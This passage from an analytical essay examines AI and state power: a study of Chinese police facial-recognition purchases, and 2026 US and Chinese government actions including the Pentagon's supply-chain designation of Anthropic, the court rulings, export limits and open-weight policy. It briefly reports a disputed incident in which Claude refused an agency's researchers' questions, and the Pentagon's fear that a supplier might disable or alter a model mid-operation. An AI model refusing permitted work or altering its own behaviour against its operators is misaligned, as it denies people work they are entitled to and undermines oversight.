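where A is the local stock of security contracts, in standard deviations above the average. At the average stock the effect is 0.92. One standard deviation higher, it is 0.69, a quarter less. Where agencies had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result isn't just a sign of well-run local government.

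The evidence for this second step is weaker than for the first because prefectures chose how much facial recognition to buy, whereas no one controlled the weather. A prefecture that bought more may also have repressed people in ways the data don't record. The researchers checked past unrest, police hiring and officials' chances of promotion, and none explained the result. In the basic version of the analysis, the reduction is significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce one as large up to one time in ten. The evidence is stronger when the analysis allows for differences in population.

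The study by Beraja and colleagues shows that police purchases of AI can be self-reinforcing. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a company was producing about 49 per cent more software, including commercial products, and companies with these contracts became about three times as likely to start exporting. The study covers only China, which has an established one-party government, and an older technology than today's language models. The researchers don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their study also offers no evidence that safety rules lead to repression, since the police bought these systems for control from the start.

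### When rulers need fewer people

Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. The technology was replacing some of the people who would otherwise have patrolled the streets, but not the people who make arrests. The historical record is therefore a poor guide to more capable AI, which might replace them too.

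In every case so far, a ruler has needed many people to carry out orders. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon of South Korea declared martial law and told the army to seize the National Assembly. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the attempt failed that night because the public and parliamentary staff resisted and some of the security forces hesitated. If machines had done the soldiers' work, people might still have resisted, but hesitation among the troops could not have helped stop the attempt.

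People who disobey can prevent catastrophes as well as tyranny. Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. He judged it a false alarm and didn't report it as an attack. An automatic system that relied on the sensors might have started a nuclear war. A system better at spotting false alarms might have been safer than most officers, and an AI soldier could in principle refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened conscript, but there are no past cases of either kind of system.

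Lührmann and Rooney's estimate for states of emergency also uses data from a period when leaders needed officials, judges and soldiers to cooperate. Statistical adjustment can't remove the effect of that need, because it was present in every country and every year. If leaders no longer needed that cooperation, the estimated 75 per cent increase in risk could be far too low, and nobody can work out by how much from data that end in 2016.

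## How governments used power over AI in 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments used existing legal powers against AI companies and proposed new powers. Hardly any of these powers came from laws about AI safety, so the cases mostly show how officials use the powers they already have.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military use had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept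 those two. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't address the surveillance that AI had made possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since using the Act would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

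One of the laws the Secretary used was 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage. It lets him exclude a supplier from those systems if "an adversary" might subvert them. He must first consult officials, find in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The law doesn't let him tell contractors whom else they may do business with.

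Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo written after the public announcements. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The measures also affected Anthropic's business outside the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in place, would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026.

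Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing, and gone beyond what § 3252 allows. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

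Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to end a contract, but a much weaker reason to stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's announcement would have done.

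### The same facts under another law

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Notice & Comment, a legal blog, calls the statute rarely used and notes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Anthropic challenged this designation separately, in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit).

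That court was much more reluctant to intervene. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Those two upheld the designation on 25 September.

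| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Effect of skipping required steps | Helped to make the designation unlawful | Harmless error |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, a response to a refused contract term |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the Pentagon | Designation remains in force |

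The difference in wording mattered. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning about § 3252 instead of rejecting it. Under the broader definition, the way Anthropic trained Claude could itself be a risk, even if the company had no access to the model afterwards.

The judges also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. The appeals court thought the Pentagon's fear reasonable partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In Lin's account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and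 Anthropic had helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

If training an unpredictable model is enough to make a supplier a risk, nearly every AI company could be one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly predicts that the government could use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

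On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The prediction relies on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive.

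Anthropic's victory in California only partly protects it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed only one win to create risks for everyone who relies on Claude for federal work.

OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon make it harder to believe that the limits themselves were intolerable. In July 2026 OpenAI said its contracts also excluded mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the two companies' terms may differ in important ways. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

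### Restricting foreigners' access in June

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use a model, but in June the government imposed a limit of its own, an order barring non-Americans from Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic took both models offline, so Americans lost access too. The government, not a court, ended the restriction on one of them, Fable, around the start of July.

The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* describes the order as part of a wider effort to restrict foreigners' access to American AI. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls from advanced chips to cloud AI services. The government also approved customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Deciding who may use a model amounts to a kind of licensing, and a licensing law could at least set deadlines for such decisions and let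 companies appeal. The National Security Agency's testing programme, which Trump created by executive order on 2 June, is voluntary.

The June order shows how easily a government can withdraw a closed model. Officials had to instruct only one company, because nobody else had the weights. But they couldn't stop foreigners from using other models. On 13 June Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2, which R Street Institute's *Model Panic* places within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. That comparison is probably too generous, since GLM-5.2 clearly trailed the best closed model on a general index that month.

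The American Conservative argues that blocking legitimate foreign customers sends them to competitors, who then improve and keep the business. This is a strong commercial objection, because a company that wants a customer service chatbot can easily accept a slightly weaker model. It applies less to someone planning a cyberattack, who may be hindered more by using a model half a year behind the best. But the order lasted only about a month in Fable's case, so it can't have given defenders much extra time.

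### The American dispute over open weights

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day K3 overtook Fable on a leaderboard for designing the visible parts of websites, becoming the first Chinese model to lead it. K3 was weak at hacking, so the leaderboard was a poor guide to how dangerous it was.

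Reports then suggested that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. In response, the industry letter of 24 July, which Microsoft published, compared open models to open-source software. Early open-source programmers had challenged the belief that companies must keep tight control of their code. Their work now supports most of the internet, and the American military uses it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* goes further and calls policies that impede open-weight development at home the greatest single potential threat to American leadership in AI.

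The comparison with software is only partly helpful, because most users of an open-source program want its flaws fixed, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep the unfixed version.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a better argument for openness, and one closer to the worry about tyranny. An open-weight model is the only AI a user can really own, because a company can change the terms of a closed model or withdraw it. This had just happened to Anthropic's customers in June. The essay also acknowledges that once a model's weights are published, nobody can keep it from criminals.

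The White House reportedly preferred selective bans in July, and the federal government later restricted one Chinese company, DeepSeek. In December, *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) described the restriction as the latest sign that supply chain powers were becoming an important way to deal with the security risks of new technology.

Such powers mainly control what government agencies and their contractors buy. They can protect a federal computer system from a supplier the government distrusts, and that distrust may be well founded if the supplier is a foreign company under an authoritarian government. But the order doesn't apply to a fraudster who isn't a federal contractor, and it can't take DeepSeek's weights away from him once he has downloaded them.

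### Openness and control in China

In July, China's leaders both promoted open models and prepared to restrict them. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of an AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The next day, President Xi Jinping urged an audience there to seize a "historic opportunity" to encourage open source, but he also warned about the technology's rapid progress.

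Other countries already depend on Chinese model weights. The Japanese company Rakuten built its AI 3.0 model on DeepSeek V3, partly with government money, and Singapore's main national model uses Alibaba's Qwen. These models would keep working if China stopped publishing new weights, but their makers would have to get improvements elsewhere.

Nine days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* noted that the limits might apply only to future models. It also argued that officials had apparently not considered the security risks serious enough to block open releases, since China had long had the power to do so.

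On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them related to AI. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three conditions:

| Condition | Chinese models it would cover in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
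| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| "Global leading capability", meaning a place in the world's top ten on a recognised ranking | Uncertain, because rankings disagree |

These details come from ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. A developer could avoid the size condition by building a model slightly below 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten condition would be much harder to avoid because it covers rankings of safety, training efficiency and number of uses as well as overall performance, so officials could apply it to almost any successful model. The American appeals court case had just shown how a government can use such a broad term.

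The draft exempts technology that is already public, including published weights. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule is final. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). That would let Chinese companies continue selling their services while keeping the weights at home, where the state could supervise them.

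Part of the proposal took effect at once, so companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies beforehand until the final list is ready. The rule clearly covers selling or licensing technology to foreigners, or giving them control of it. It is less clear whether publishing model weights counts as an export, but the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

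Consultation on the draft was due to end on 15 November, and the final rules will determine which exports need approval. CNAS's October article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described a potential shift away from China's long support for open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so. The exemption for published models and the wide scope of the top-ten condition both fit her view.

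### Voluntary limits

American companies also accepted some limits without a law. On 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court, it joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House accord. The Associated Press described this as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. (Illinois will require independent audits by law from 2028.)

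The accord is voluntary and gives officials no new legal power, which should reassure people who fear tyranny. But a company may find it hard to refuse a president whose government recently tried to cut it off from its customers. If companies feel bound by the accord, it may be because of this kind of pressure, which no court reviews.

Some companies also wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*. He called the delay a precaution, not a response to any particular attack. Internal checks had reportedly found more than 18,000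 security problems that needed attention. He also proposed that developers wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.

Amodei estimated that American models led Chinese models by no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead, which limits how often a company can delay on its own. The delay also left open-weight developers free to continue at full speed.

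### A warning against new powers, or a reason to write them narrowly

Patel saw the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning against giving the state new powers over AI. The later rulings support part of his argument. Two judges accepted a very broad reading of "supply chain risk", resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved, and excused the Pentagon for skipping steps that Congress required. A government that invoked national security under a new AI law might well get the same deference.

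Even without an AI safety law, Hegseth could use procurement laws from 2010 and 2018. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to narrow them, for example by requiring evidence of hostile intent before an agency can exclude an American supplier.

The two rulings also offer legislators guidance for drafting any new power. A law that covers harm by "an adversary" is harder to stretch than one that covers "any person". Required steps protect a company only if skipping them makes the decision invalid, and Congress could say so in the law. It also matters whether a court hears the case before or after the penalty begins. Anthropic had to go to court after its penalty had begun, and one designation was still in force nearly nine months later. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices in November, the state had to make its case to a court, and OpenAI, which called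 the suit unfair, could defend itself before paying anything.

These cases show that a government can do serious damage to a company within hours, while the courts take weeks or months to respond. None amounts to tyranny as defined here, because Anthropic could still criticise the government, sue it and win. The cases can't show how often governments would abuse a new power, since the American ones all involve one administration in one year.

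### Whether the restrictions contained anything

The American measures did little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and most weren't designed to. The Anthropic designation concerned what the Pentagon could do with a model it already had. The June order kept two closed models from foreigners, but only briefly. The DeepSeek order limits what federal buyers use but doesn't remove any published copies.

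China's proposal could have a much larger effect on diffusion, because it could stop the companies that make nearly all of the leading open models from publishing new ones. But protecting intellectual property appears to be the main reason for the controls on frontier models, so China could relax them when openness suits its interests. Kimi K3 is large enough to need an export licence under the proposal, but its weights had already been public for three months when the ministry published the draft.
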